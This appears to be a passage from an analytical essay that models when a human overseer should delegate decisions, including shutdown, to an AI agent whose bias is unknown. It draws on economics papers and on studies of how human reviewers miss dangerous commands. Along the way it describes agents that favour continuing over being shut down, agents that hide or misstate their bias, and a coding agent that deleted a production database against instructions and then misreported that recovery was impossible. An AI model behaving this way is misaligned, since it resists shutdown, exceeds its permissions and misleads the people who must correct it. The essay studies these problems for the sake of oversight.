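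An informed overseer must compare *k* with the value of her information. At a bias of 0.5, looking at the evidence and hearing a two-way recommendation is worth 0.210, which is 0.060 more than delegation. If one unit is worth ten hours of work, review is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 36 minutes. At a bias of 2, the difference rises to 0.097, or about 58 minutes.

These break-even points produce abrupt rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers many actions at once, where *c* is the cost of reviewing one of them and *h* is the expected harm from leaving one unreviewed. If errors do not spread, the overseer should review everything when *h* exceeds *c* and nothing when it doesn't. If unreviewed errors lead to others, the cost per action with a share *a* unreviewed becomes

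*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

where *β* measures how strongly errors spread. A middle course can then be best, with *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*) as long as that lies between 0 and 1. When *h* is a third of *c* and *β* is 2, for instance, the overseer should review half of the actions.

AI reviewers seem to follow the abrupt version. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude sessions reviewed AI-written drafts under instructions that counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking everything saved time overall if the error rate was above 4.5 per cent. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, and reviewers switched from one to the other near that rate. The experiment is not direct evidence of how people check.

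### An agent that minds being shut down

The agent in the model dislikes continuing a bad task as much as the overseer does. This assumption is optimistic, because a system might favour continuing even when the task is bad, for example because its training rewarded finished work.

Suppose the agent gets an extra benefit *c* from continuing whether the task is good or bad, instead of the bonus for good tasks. In the original example, with *p* at 0.4, setting *c* to 0.2 gives the agent a cutoff of 0.5, as a bias of 0.5 did. But reports stop being informative once *c* exceeds about 0.71, whereas the limit for the earlier kind of bias was 5. At *c* = 1 the agent prefers to continue on any evidence, and delegation is worth −0.2. An overseer who expected the task to be good would not be helped either, because such an agent never recommends stopping.

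Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, shows that for decisions like this one, with two states and two actions, delegation is strictly valuable only if the principal would make the same choices as the agent after seeing the agent's information. If either party prefers one action in every state, the principal never strictly gains by delegating. The agent in Xu's paper is a human, such as a social worker who sees an algorithm's risk score, but the mathematics applies equally to a software agent.

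Xu also finds that the principal can be worse off when the agent is better informed, so a more capable system is not necessarily safer to put in charge of its own shutdown. For example, an overseer might want to continue only if the task is more likely good than bad, while the agent continues at any probability above 0.45. Both initially put the probability that the task is good at 0.4. If the agent's evidence can move its belief only to 0.35 or 0.44, it always stops, as the overseer would want. Somewhat better evidence might move its belief to 0.33 or 0.48, and at 0.48 the agent continues when the overseer would have stopped. Delegation is useful to her only if the evidence can push the agent's belief above 0.5.

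### Shutdown as a question of when

If a task isn't shut down, the same decision comes up again a minute later. This repetition helps the overseer if the agent wants to stop too late. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, study a principal who can act at any moment and an agent who keeps advising her. In one of their examples, a plant manager wants the plant to close later than headquarters does.

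Suppose the right moment to stop is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and two hours into a run, and the agent would always stop seven and a half minutes late. (These numbers are converted to hours from an investment example in their appendix.) If the agent can send only one message at the start, it can credibly distinguish only "before 1 hour 45 minutes" from "after", and we calculate that the overseer's typical error is about 11.5 minutes.

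If the agent can speak up at any time, it waits until its own preferred moment and then recommends stopping. The overseer realises that her best moment has passed, and since she can't go back to it, she stops at once. If the agent still hasn't recommended stopping by 1 hour 52½ minutes, she stops anyway. Her typical error falls to about 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 if the agent decides. The best cap on the agent's discretion gives the same error, but here she doesn't have to commit to anything in advance.

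She has no similar protection against an agent that wants to stop too early, because she can always respond to its recommendation by waiting. In that case Grenadier and colleagues find, as Dessein did, that delegation is better when the bias is small. For agents that want to stop too late, the working-paper version, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015), concludes that delegating decisions such as plant closures is never optimal.

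That conclusion seems to us the best theoretical argument for leaving the shutdown decision to humans, but it depends on an overseer who can listen all the time without giving anything up. If she reads messages every few hours, hours may pass before she acts on a recommendation to stop. The agent could pause while it waits, which delays good tasks, or carry on, in which case errors may build up. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found in exploratory tests on two sets of agent logs that earlier incidents helped to predict later ones. They note that slow detection could let incidents accumulate before a human takes over, although their model assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly.

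### Overseers who miss things

The accept-or-reject model assumes that the overseer makes the best use of whatever she knows, but people who review software agents often do not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. During each session, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

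Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. Still, the result puts a limit on what review is worth. In our example, delegation to an agent with a bias of 0.5 loses 0.15 from bad tasks that continue. A reviewer who never stopped a good task would recover about 0.020 if she caught 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, and less than 0.008 if she caught 5 per cent. Both figures are well below the 0.060 that a well-informed overseer's review was worth.

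Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission. People may examine a plan more carefully than a request that follows dozens of others, though plans may simply contain more to object to.

Reviewers may not realize that they are missing things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Better displays may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully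 change their accuracy. An overseer who overrates her own evidence will overrule good recommendations too often, and the model does not account for that mistake.

### Harm that cannot be undone

If the agent also counts the loss from continuing a bad task, making that loss much larger changes the example less than one might expect. When *R*_B rises from 1 to 10, the agent with a bias of 0.5 raises its own cutoff to 0.91, close to the overseer's 0.94. The largest bias at which reports still work falls from 5 to about 1.1.

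Problems arise when the agent does not count the whole loss. An agent that has no bias towards good tasks but treats a loss of 10 as a loss of 1 keeps a cutoff of 0.6. Delegating to it is worth −0.70, and its recommendation to continue is also worthless to the overseer. She should shut the task down unless she has evidence of her own.

Yan and colleagues mention a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent misused its discretion and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An overseer who relied on that report might have given up on data she could still restore.

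Rejection is final in the model, although stopping is often easier to reverse than continuing. Suppose the overseer can pause the task, find out for certain whether it is good, and restart a good one with the loss of a fifth of its value. In the original example, pausing every time is worth 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, which is twice what she could get from seeing the agent's signal. The advantage shrinks if the pause loses more of the task's value or the investigation is inconclusive.

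Practical advice is similar. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or uncertain. It also recommends measuring how many planted errors the reviewers catch under a realistic workload. Anthropic, whose own figures favour the automated check, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In most projects, such changes are rare enough that a reviewer could give each one more than a glance.

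## What changes when the overseer does not know the agent's bias

An overseer who sets a cap at 1 − *b* has to know *b*. With a new AI system she may have only a rough idea, for example that it usually does what she would want and occasionally runs far too long. Economists model this by assuming that the agent knows its own bias while the overseer knows only the possible values and their probabilities. Figures below without a named source are our own calculations. Until we return to shutdown, they use the uniform model with squared losses, in which ten hours count as 1.

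### The average bias understates the cost of delegation

Under full delegation, the overseer loses *b*² when the agent's bias is *b*, so her expected loss is the average of *b*². This equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias, so a higher variance raises her expected loss even if the average bias stays the same.

Suppose the agent has no bias nine times in ten and a bias of 0.6, or six hours, the rest of the time. Its average bias is 0.06, or 36 minutes. If the bias were known to be 0.06, the expected loss from delegation would be 0.0036. With the uncertain bias, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, ten times as much, and all of it comes from the rare case where the agent is biased.

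Trial runs can easily mislead an overseer about such an agent. If the bias varies independently from run to run, ten trials will show no bias about 35 per cent of the time. Even an overseer who estimates the average bias exactly will underestimate the loss from delegation if she squares that average.

### How reports can overtake full delegation

Now let the bias be +0.3 or −0.3 with equal chance. The agent either runs tasks three hours too long or stops them three hours too early, and only the agent knows which. The overseer loses 0.09 if she delegates fully. If she knew the direction of the bias, a bias this large would make the agent's reports uninformative, and she would lose 0.0833.

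Suppose the agent can say only "long" or "short". The situation is symmetric, so we look for an equilibrium in which the overseer's two responses are equally far from 0.5. The agent then says "long" whenever its ideal action is above 0.5. With the upward bias, its ideal action is θ + 0.3, so it says "long" when θ is above 0.2. With the downward bias, its ideal action is θ − 0.3, so it says "long" only when θ is above 0.8.

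When the overseer hears "long", she has to allow for both kinds of agent. The upward kind says it in 80 per cent of states, which average 0.6, and the downward kind in 20 per cent, which average 0.9. Her best action is therefore

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

By the same reasoning, her best response to "short" is 0.34. The midpoint of the two is 0.5, as we assumed, so neither side wants to change its behaviour. Each action is 0.16 away from the average, and her loss is the variance she started with less the variance that the reports explain:

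1/12 − 0.16² = 0.0577.

Suppose the agent's bias is either +*b* or −*b* and the overseer does not know which. The overseer then chooses 0.25 + *b*² or 0.75 − *b*², depending on the agent's report, and the expected loss is 1/12 − (0.25 − *b*²)². At *b* = 0.2 this loss is 0.0392, which is slightly less than the 0.04 from full delegation and also less than the loss when the overseer decides alone.

The agent can be much more precise than this. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) describes an equilibrium in which the agent names the action it wants, anywhere between *b* and 1 − *b*, and the overseer takes it. Suppose the bias is two hours either way and the agent asks for five hours. Either the right length is three hours and the agent wants two more, or it is seven and the agent wants two fewer. Both are equally likely, so five hours is the overseer's best choice. An agent that wants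 less than two hours or more than eight asks for the nearest length in that range. The overseer's loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Size of bias | Full delegation | Best reports, direction known | Two messages, direction unknown | Ottaviani's equilibrium, direction unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 | 0.0221 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 | 0.0392 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.0577 | 0.0540 |
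| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 | 0.0752 | 0.0747 |

Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to an expert whose bias is uncertain. Unlike Dessein, they concluded that a decision maker may do better by keeping control and asking for advice.

Reports do no better than limited discretion if the overseer can commit. She could get the same result without a report by letting the agent choose either 0.34 or 0.66. She could also permit everything from *b* to 1 − *b*, which reproduces Ottaviani's equilibrium and is the best she can do with a fixed set. The advantage of reports is that they require no commitment. At ±0.2, the two-message equilibrium leads to 2.9 or 7.1 hours. Kolotilin and colleagues' overseer would offer the same two options to an agent with a known two-hour bias, but she had to make every other length unavailable.

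### Why the odds have to be fairly even

Ottaviani's equilibrium requires the two possible directions of the agent's bias to be exactly equally likely. If one direction is more likely, precise reports fail for the same reason as when the bias is known.

When the overseer does not know the agent's bias, each interval of states is longer than the one before by four times the *average* bias, except near the ends of the range. With a known bias, the difference is 4*b*. The expected loss from delegation is the average of *b*². A large bias that is about equally likely to point either way therefore causes a large loss under delegation but makes reports only slightly less precise.

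For a bias of size 0.3, the overseer's loss in the two-message equilibrium is 0.0577 when both directions are equally likely, 0.0614 when the odds are three to one, 0.0693 when they are nine to one, and 0.0833 when the direction is certain. So even a one-in-ten chance that the agent leans the other way makes its reports somewhat useful. Li's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* likewise finds that the decision maker does better when the bias is smaller or its distribution is more balanced.

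Reports can also be better than full delegation when the bias never points downwards. Suppose the agent is unbiased nine times in ten and otherwise wants six extra hours. One equilibrium has three messages, which lead to about 1.5, 4.4 and 7.3 hours. The unbiased agent picks whichever is closest to the truth, and the biased one always picks the longest. The overseer's loss is 0.0242, compared with 0.036 under full delegation and 0.0170 under delegation capped at 8.1 hours. If the bias were known to be 0.06, the average here, her loss would be 0.0189 with reports and 0.0036 with full delegation, so the uncertainty reverses the ranking of the two.

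Ottaviani conjectures that when the bias is uncertain but positive on average, delegation still beats reports as the bias becomes small. Our example doesn't contradict this, since a bias of six hours out of ten is not small. An overseer who is sure that the agent has a small bias in one direction, but unsure exactly how small, should probably still delegate, as Dessein recommends.

### When learning the bias makes advice worse

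Oddly, the table shows that at a bias of 0.3, reports are useful only if the overseer doesn't know the direction of the bias.

Suppose that, starting from the two-message equilibrium, the overseer learns the bias is upward, and the agent knows she has learned it. She now takes "long" to mean that θ is above 0.2, so she chooses 0.6, and "short" to mean that θ is below 0.2, so she chooses 0.1. The midpoint between her two choices has fallen to 0.35, so the agent says "long" whenever θ is above 0.05. She corrects again, to 0.525 and 0.025, and now the agent says "long" in every state. When she did not know the direction of the bias, she could not correct this much, because half the time the correction would have gone the wrong way.

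Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare a rule that forces an expert to disclose its bias with one that lets the expert reveal it only through cheap talk. In many of the cases they study, both parties can do better without disclosure. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, restate the result for the uniform model in which the direction of the bias is unknown, where it holds if the bias is not too large. In our example with a bias of 0.2, disclosure raises the overseer's loss from 0.0293 to 0.0608 and the agent's from 0.0213 to 0.1008.

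This is not a reason to avoid testing AI systems. An overseer who can commit loses nothing by learning the direction of the bias, because a cap at 1 − *b* gives her the same loss of 0.0293 when she knows the bias is upward. If she finds out without the agent realising it, the agent keeps asking for what it wants, she subtracts two hours from most of its requests, and her loss falls to about 0.0053. The damage comes when the bias becomes common knowledge, which may happen anyway, since an agent that notices its requests are being cut by two hours could work out why.

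The overseer could also ask the agent what its bias is, but a strongly biased agent would rather pass for a mildly biased one. Suppose the possible biases are half an hour and two hours, and the overseer believes whatever the agent says about its bias. An agent with the two-hour bias loses 0.101 in the conversation that follows if it admits its bias, but only 0.041 if it claims the half-hour bias. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, consider whether the decision maker could reward honesty with a more informative conversation afterwards. They prove that with one expert this can't work in pure strategies, because a reward large enough to keep the more biased type honest also tempts the less biased type to lie.

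Two experts competing for the same job can both reveal their biases truthfully in equilibrium, but whether they do depends partly on how bad it is for an expert not to be hired. An AI system's objective may not depend on whether the overseer uses it or a rival, so it is hard to say what would make not being chosen bad for the system.

This changes when the agent can withhold facts but cannot fake them, as when the overseer can check anything it shows her. Li and Liu study such an agent, which may or may not know the state. Suppose it knows the state half the time, its bias is two hours in an unknown direction, and it shows her nothing. She has no reason to lean either way, so she allows five hours. If she knew that the agent wanted long runs, she would suspect it of hiding a low number and allow only 4.2 hours. That would be a mistake whenever the agent did not know the state, and her expected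 loss would rise from 0.0523 to 0.0555. But if the agent always knew the state, knowing its bias would help her, because it would show her nothing only when it was hiding something.

In all these models, the overseer knows that the agent may be biased. Ottaviani also considers readers who take every recommendation literally. If a share *p* of readers correct for the bias and the agent cannot tell which ones they are, in one equilibrium the agent exaggerates by *b*/(1 − *p*). With a half-hour bias and half the readers correcting, it adds a full hour. The readers who correct subtract the hour and learn the exact state, while the literal readers run every task an hour too long. Training more readers to correct makes the agent exaggerate more, which hurts the remaining literal readers and lowers readers' average welfare. Ottaviani doubts that average welfare would still fall if actions had to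 stay within a fixed range, as running times usually do.

### An agent that knows only part of what matters

An overseer may also be unsure how much the agent knows. Dessein's result survives simple noise in the agent's information. In Ottaviani's version, the agent's signal is exactly right with probability *t* and otherwise unrelated to the truth, and the agent can't tell which. Each interval is then 4*b*/*t* longer than the one before, instead of 4*b*, so reports become vaguer. With a two-hour bias, they are informative only if the signal is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The noise makes delegation worse too, but delegation still beats reports whenever reports are informative.

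The ranking of delegation and communication can change when the agent knows some of the relevant facts but not others. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, find that the facts the expert doesn't know can make its reports better or worse, or even fully revealing, depending on a statistic they call the effective bias. They also find that giving the informed party authority may be a mistake, and that no general ranking of the two holds even when the parties' preferences are arbitrarily close.

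With squared losses, reports can be fully revealing. Suppose the agent's ideal running time will be either two hours above or two hours below the overseer's, with equal chance, depending on something the agent hasn't seen. The agent has no reason to slant its report in either direction, so it can tell her exactly what it knows. The size of the possible disagreement doesn't affect what it reports. Agastya and colleagues likewise find that, with squared losses, the riskiness of the unknown part has no effect on the quality of the reports.

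In a second example, also not theirs, the agent is nearly aligned but should not make the decision. Suppose the right running time is the sum of what the agent knows and an adjustment that only the overseer will learn, such as how soon a customer needs the server back. The adjustment is zero on average and independent of what the agent knows. If the agent reports, the overseer adds the adjustment herself, and her loss is the same as in the basic model, 0.0159 at a half-hour bias. If the agent decides, her loss is *b*² plus the variance of the adjustment. At a half-hour bias, reporting is therefore better when the standard deviation of the adjustment is more than about 70 minutes. A smaller bias favours reporting here, because the loss from reporting shrinks towards zero with the bias, while the loss from delegation never falls below the variance.

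Overseers who doubt one adviser often consult another, but this can make the first less honest. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader with some information of her own can pay to consult a loyal adviser whose views are close to hers, a better-informed expert, or both. Each adviser has a yes-or-no signal. The more information the leader has, the less she responds to each report, so a lie moves her decision less and becomes more tempting. If both advisers were equally well informed, an adviser consulted alone would report honestly with a bias of up to 0.125, but only up to 0.1 if both were consulted. *The Choice of Political Advisors* finds that the leader may therefore do better to drop the loyal adviser to keep the expert honest. When she is unsure of the expert's bias, a higher chance that the expert shares her views can justify consulting both.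 A developer who uses a weaker, more trusted model as an adviser alongside a stronger one faces a similar problem if the stronger model changes its reports because the other is also consulted.

### The shutdown decision again

In the earlier shutdown example, where the task had a 40 per cent chance of being good, delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.5 was worth 0.15 and delegating to one with a bias of 12.5 was worth −0.09. Suppose the overseer thinks the agent is the first kind with probability *q* and the second kind otherwise. Delegation is worth

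0.15*q* − 0.09(1 − *q*) = 0.24*q* − 0.09,

which is positive only if *q* is above 0.375.

If the overseer keeps the decision and asks for a recommendation, each kind of agent recommends what it would have done itself. She follows the recommendation above 0.375, which gives her the same value as delegation, and shuts the task down below it, which gives her zero. Keeping the decision is therefore never worse than delegating when review uses no time or other resources. Garfagnini and colleagues proved this for a known bias, and it also holds for this mixture of agents. If review does use resources and she has no information of her own, she should again decide without asking, delegating above 0.375 and shutting the task down below it.

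The average bias is misleading here too, but this time it makes delegation look worse than it is. At *q* = 0.5 the average is 6.5, and delegating to an agent known to have that bias would be worth −0.028, whereas delegating to the agent whose bias is uncertain is worth +0.03. The direction changes because, with squared losses, each further hour of bias does more damage than the last. In a yes-or-no decision, a biased agent can do no worse than let every task continue, so beyond some point extra bias adds little harm.

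The required confidence depends heavily on how bad the second kind of agent is. If it would continue whatever the evidence, delegating to it is worth −0.2, and *q* has to exceed 0.57. If it is instead the earlier agent that treats a loss of 10 as a loss of 1, delegating to it is worth −0.70, while delegating to the kind that counts the whole loss and has a bias of 0.5 is worth only 0.02. The overseer would then have to be more than 97 per cent sure that she had the better kind.

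Malavolti, Loss and Vergé consider a binary decision in which the expert has no systematic bias in *Communication and Binary Decisions*. Whenever there is an equilibrium in which the decision maker leaves the decision to the expert, that equilibrium is the best one for both on average. Their case is more favourable than ours because both kinds of agent in the shutdown example lean towards continuing.

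Learning the agent's bias cannot hurt the overseer in this example, because each kind of agent makes the same recommendation whether or not she knows its kind. If a perfect test identified the kind, she would follow the first and ignore the second, and this policy is worth 0.15*q*. The test is most valuable at *q* = 0.375, where it adds 0.056, or about 34 minutes of work if one unit is worth ten hours. It adds almost nothing if she is already nearly certain which kind she has.

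## How much misalignment better judgement can offset

In most of the models so far, the agent knew the facts and the overseer had to worry only about what it wanted. A real system also makes mistakes, and the overseer pays for both. Suppose that in the running-time model the agent's choice misses by its bias *b* plus a random error with variance *e*². Delegation then costs her *b*² + *e*², while guessing costs her 0.0833. With a two-hour bias, delegation beats guessing until the agent's typical error reaches about 2.1 hours. (Figures without a named source are again our own calculations.)

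The overseer may also misjudge the bias. A bias of four hours makes delegation worse than guessing. But according to a formula in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, an overseer who finds it too much effort to study the facts herself will still delegate if she thinks this bias is less than 72 per cent of its true size.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Levinstein and colleagues combine uncertainty about the agent's beliefs and values with uncertainty about its *reach*, meaning the actions open to it.

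### Trusting an agent with every decision

Take first an agent that shares the overseer's values, so that only its beliefs can lead it astray. She *totally trusts* it if, for any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, learning that the agent's estimate of *X* is at least *t* would bring her own estimate to at least *t*:

E_overseer[*X* | E_agent(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deference Done Better* that when there are finitely many possible states, a person would hand an agent every decision if and only if they totally trust it.

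One half of the proof is simple. Suppose the principal would value a project at only 8 if she learned that the agent values it at 10 or more, and the alternative is a sure payment just under 10. The agent takes the project in exactly those cases where she would prefer the payment, so she should not delegate this decision.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate total trust with two equally likely states, which we can read as "the server belongs to the test" and "the server is real". In the first state the agent is 80 per cent sure that the server belongs to the test, and in the second it is 90 per cent sure that the server is real. A bet on either state pays 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In the first state the agent expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from betting on the test and −0.6 from betting on a real server. In the second it expects −0.8 from betting on the test and 0.8 from betting on a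 real server. It always picks the winning bet, so delegation is worth 1 to the overseer. If she chooses alone, either bet is worth 0. She would delegate any other decision about these two states, because the agent's probabilities are always closer to the truth than hers.

She can have total trust in the agent without copying its opinions. If she heard that it was 80 per cent sure of the test, she would become certain of the test, because the agent holds that opinion only in the first state.

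Total trust requires more than accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three states, to which the overseer assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. She expects the agent to be more accurate than she is on every yes-or-no question, by every standard measure of accuracy. But whatever the agent turns out to believe, it will expect to profit from a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three states, while she expects to lose 0.26 on it. Yes-or-no forecasts alone therefore cannot establish that an agent deserves total trust.

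### When the agent's values differ

The requirement is stricter when the overseer and the agent have different values. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the overseer would delegate every decision only if the agent prefers one action to another whenever she would strictly prefer it after learning the agent's beliefs and values. She must also find one event at least as likely as another whenever the agent finds it more likely.

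A single disagreement is enough to make this fail. Suppose the agent would choose B where she would choose A if it had one particular set of beliefs and values. The proof constructs a decision in which the choice matters only if the agent has those beliefs and values. She does worse by delegating that decision, however good the agent is otherwise.

An agent with any fixed bias fails the test because it ranks some options differently from the overseer. For example, an agent that knows three hours is right but wants five will rank five hours above three, which reverses the overseer's order. In the running-time model, delegation still beat guessing at every bias below about 2.9 hours, because the overseer was delegating only one kind of decision.

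### Delegating one kind of decision

Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show how much less this requires. The overseer will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. She is convinced that the agent's probability will be 0.6 if it is going to rain and 0.4 if it is not, so she considers the agent badly underconfident.

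On her own she would buy at any price below 0.5. The agent buys at any price below 0.4, buys between 0.4 and 0.6 only when rain is coming, and never buys above 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it does better than she could, and at other prices it does what she would have done. She should therefore delegate, whatever the price. But if she learned that the agent's probability of rain was 0.6, she would want to buy at 0.9 and the agent would refuse, so they do not agree as the theorem requires.

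The two parties share the same values here, and the conference version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* accordingly presents the bet as a disagreement about beliefs. To add misalignment, give the agent an extra benefit *c* from every ticket it buys, and let all prices between 0 and 1 be equally likely. Its two price limits rise to 0.4 + *c* and 0.6 + *c*. Deciding alone is worth 0.125 to the overseer on average, and delegating is worth

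0.17 − *c*²/2,

as long as *c* is no more than 0.4. The agent's better judgement offsets a bias of up to 0.3, nearly a third of the prize. If its probabilities were 1 and 0 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, it would offset a bias of up to about 0.71. When she does not know *c*, the average of *c*² takes its place, as it did for an unknown bias in the running-time model.

The paper gives its own example of differing values, though its arithmetic needs correcting. A box is equally likely to hold −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and the overseer can open it or leave it shut. On her own, she leaves it shut because the average amount is −$12.50. The agent first learns one amount that is not in the box, but it values each gain or loss at the square root of its size, so a loss of 400 counts as only 20.

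An agent with the same information and her values would open the box only after ruling out the loss, and its help would be worth $29.17 to her on average. The agent with distorted values also opens it after ruling out the $25, which lowers the value to $22.92. Misalignment therefore reduces the information's value by about a fifth. The square root shrinks losses as well as gains, and the agent takes a risk that she would refuse, although the paper credits its risk aversion with shielding her from the loss. The paper also recommends delegating for a fee of $50, which is more than the agent's help is worth. The outcomes listed in the paper's appendix average about −$2, compared with zero for leaving the box shut.

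Other differences in values might help an overseer. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training systems to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned system with that preference might accept a modest payment rather than attempt a rebellion with a small chance of success.

### Asking as a third option

The framework compares delegation only with deciding alone, so it doesn't measure the value of asking for a report, the alternative that Dessein studied. This omission matters in the rain example. The essay *local trust*, which draws on work by Dorst and colleagues, points out that an overseer does better with an expert's probabilities than with her own, and better still with her own after hearing the expert's.

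Suppose the agent reports its probability before either side knows the price. The overseer buys at any price if she hears 0.6 and never buys if she hears 0.4. With truthful reports, this is worth 0.25 to her, compared with 0.17 for delegating to an unbiased agent. She gains because she can correct the agent's underconfidence, which the agent cannot do itself.

But asking the agent helps only if it is willing to tell the truth. An agent whose probability is 0.4 can claim 0.6, and she will then buy at an average price of 0.5. That purchase is worth 0.4 + *c* − 0.5 to the agent, so it lies once *c* exceeds 0.1. When *c* is 0.15 or more, its reports convey nothing, and she does no better by asking than by deciding alone.

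| Agent's extra benefit *c* | Decide alone | Ask, then decide | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.169 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

If she knows *c*, she should ask when it is below 0.1, delegate when it is between 0.1 and 0.3, and decide alone above that. A small bias is the best case for asking here, because the agent misreads its own evidence and she reads it correctly. In the running-time model, a small bias was the best case for delegation.

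The timing of the question also matters. If both sides already knew the price was 0.9, even an unbiased agent would hide a probability of 0.6 to stop her from buying a ticket it considers overpriced. A disagreement about how to read the evidence would then do the same damage as a bias.

### How reach changes the comparison

An agent with greater reach makes decisions that the overseer would never face. The framework therefore compares the problems the overseer would meet with those the agent would meet. Each problem is a gamble to accept or refuse, and refusing always gives a payoff of zero.

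If both would face the same gambles, she should choose the one that makes smaller mistakes on average, counting both losses accepted and gains refused. If the gambles differ, an agent might make larger mistakes and still gain more because it has better gambles to choose from. Herrmann and colleagues therefore score each one by subtracting the average gain captured from the average mistake, and choose the one with the lower score.

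In the paper's example, the overseer can open any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. The agent has the same beliefs and values but can also open two others, worth 2.5 and 5. Neither opens a box that it expects to lose money on. The overseer scores −0.11 and the agent −1.57, where lower is better, so she should delegate. Plain averages also favour delegation, at 0.67 per box on her own and 1.90 through the agent. She could pay the agent up to 1.23 per box and still come out ahead. The paper uses this to show that an agent's access to more options can outweigh some misalignment.

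Comparing average gains is safer than comparing scores, because the score counts a refused gain twice, as a mistake and as a gain not captured. Suppose the overseer is always offered a sure gain of 1 and takes it, while the agent is always offered a sure gain of 3 and takes it half the time. The agent gains 1.5 on average and the overseer gains 1, but the overseer has the better score, because lower is better and she scores −1 while the agent scores 0.

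Greater reach can also make delegation worse for the overseer. Adding a sixth box that is worth −20 to the overseer, and that the agent opens for reasons of its own, lowers the average from 1.90 to −1.75. The open network in Irregular's hacking exercise added this kind of reach. But Herrmann and colleagues note that even an agent trying to minimise the overseer's payoff would be worth delegating to if its worst option for her were better than her own best option. Reach may be the easiest of the three factors to control in software agents, because the overseer can often remove an action without knowing what the agent believes or wants.

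### Does the argument hold for agents that are not consistent?

Both parties in the framework maximise expected utility, so they have stable preferences and coherent probabilities and always act on them. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be circular or depend on context. They defend the results as a benchmark for rational delegation and as a lower bound on how difficult delegation is. If delegating everything to a transparent and consistent agent requires near-perfect alignment, delegating everything to an opaque one should be harder.

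The lower bound seems right for circular preferences. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A must disagree at least once with any overseer who has a definite ranking of the three.

The argument is less convincing for an agent that is unsure of its own beliefs or values, because the theorem assumes that the agent is certain of both. The agent in the two-server example is not. When the server belongs to the test, it gives a 20 per cent chance to a state in which it would hold different beliefs. The overseer would trust it with every decision, yet she would not always agree with it after learning its beliefs. For example, the agent would be only 80 per cent confident that the server belongs to the test, so it would refuse a gamble that gains 1 if the server does and loses 5 if the server is real. The overseer, having learned the agent's beliefs, would be certain of winning.

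That agent's values could differ somewhat from hers, and she would still delegate everything as long as an extra dollar never mattered more than four times as much to the agent at one payoff as at another. So the need for near-perfect alignment depends partly on the agent knowing itself perfectly, and some less ideal agents are easier to trust. This helps little in practice, because she must be sure that the agent's beliefs follow the truth.

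Delegating one kind of decision is easier to justify, because the agent need not have consistent preferences. To compare average payoffs, the overseer has to predict which gambles the agent will accept, and she could learn this by experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest alternating between delegating and deciding alone, then moving towards whichever gives higher payoffs. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning rule settled on the right choice when payoffs did not vary much. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It also fails if the agent behaves differently in situations that the trials did not cover, and whether trained systems do so is an empirical question.

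An overseer who has no probabilities she trusts can look at the best and worst cases instead. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who asks an AI system of unknown alignment which patients need a treatment, and then acts on its report. Forty per cent of patients need the treatment. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, and treating one who doesn't loses 1. The designer lets the system use an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. At best, only the smaller group needs treatment, all of its members do, and the system reports this, so the designer gains 0.4 per patient on average. At worst, nobody in the larger group needs treatment, but the system claims that two thirds of them do. This claim fits the known total of 40 per cent, so the designer treats the whole group and loses 0.6 per patient on average.

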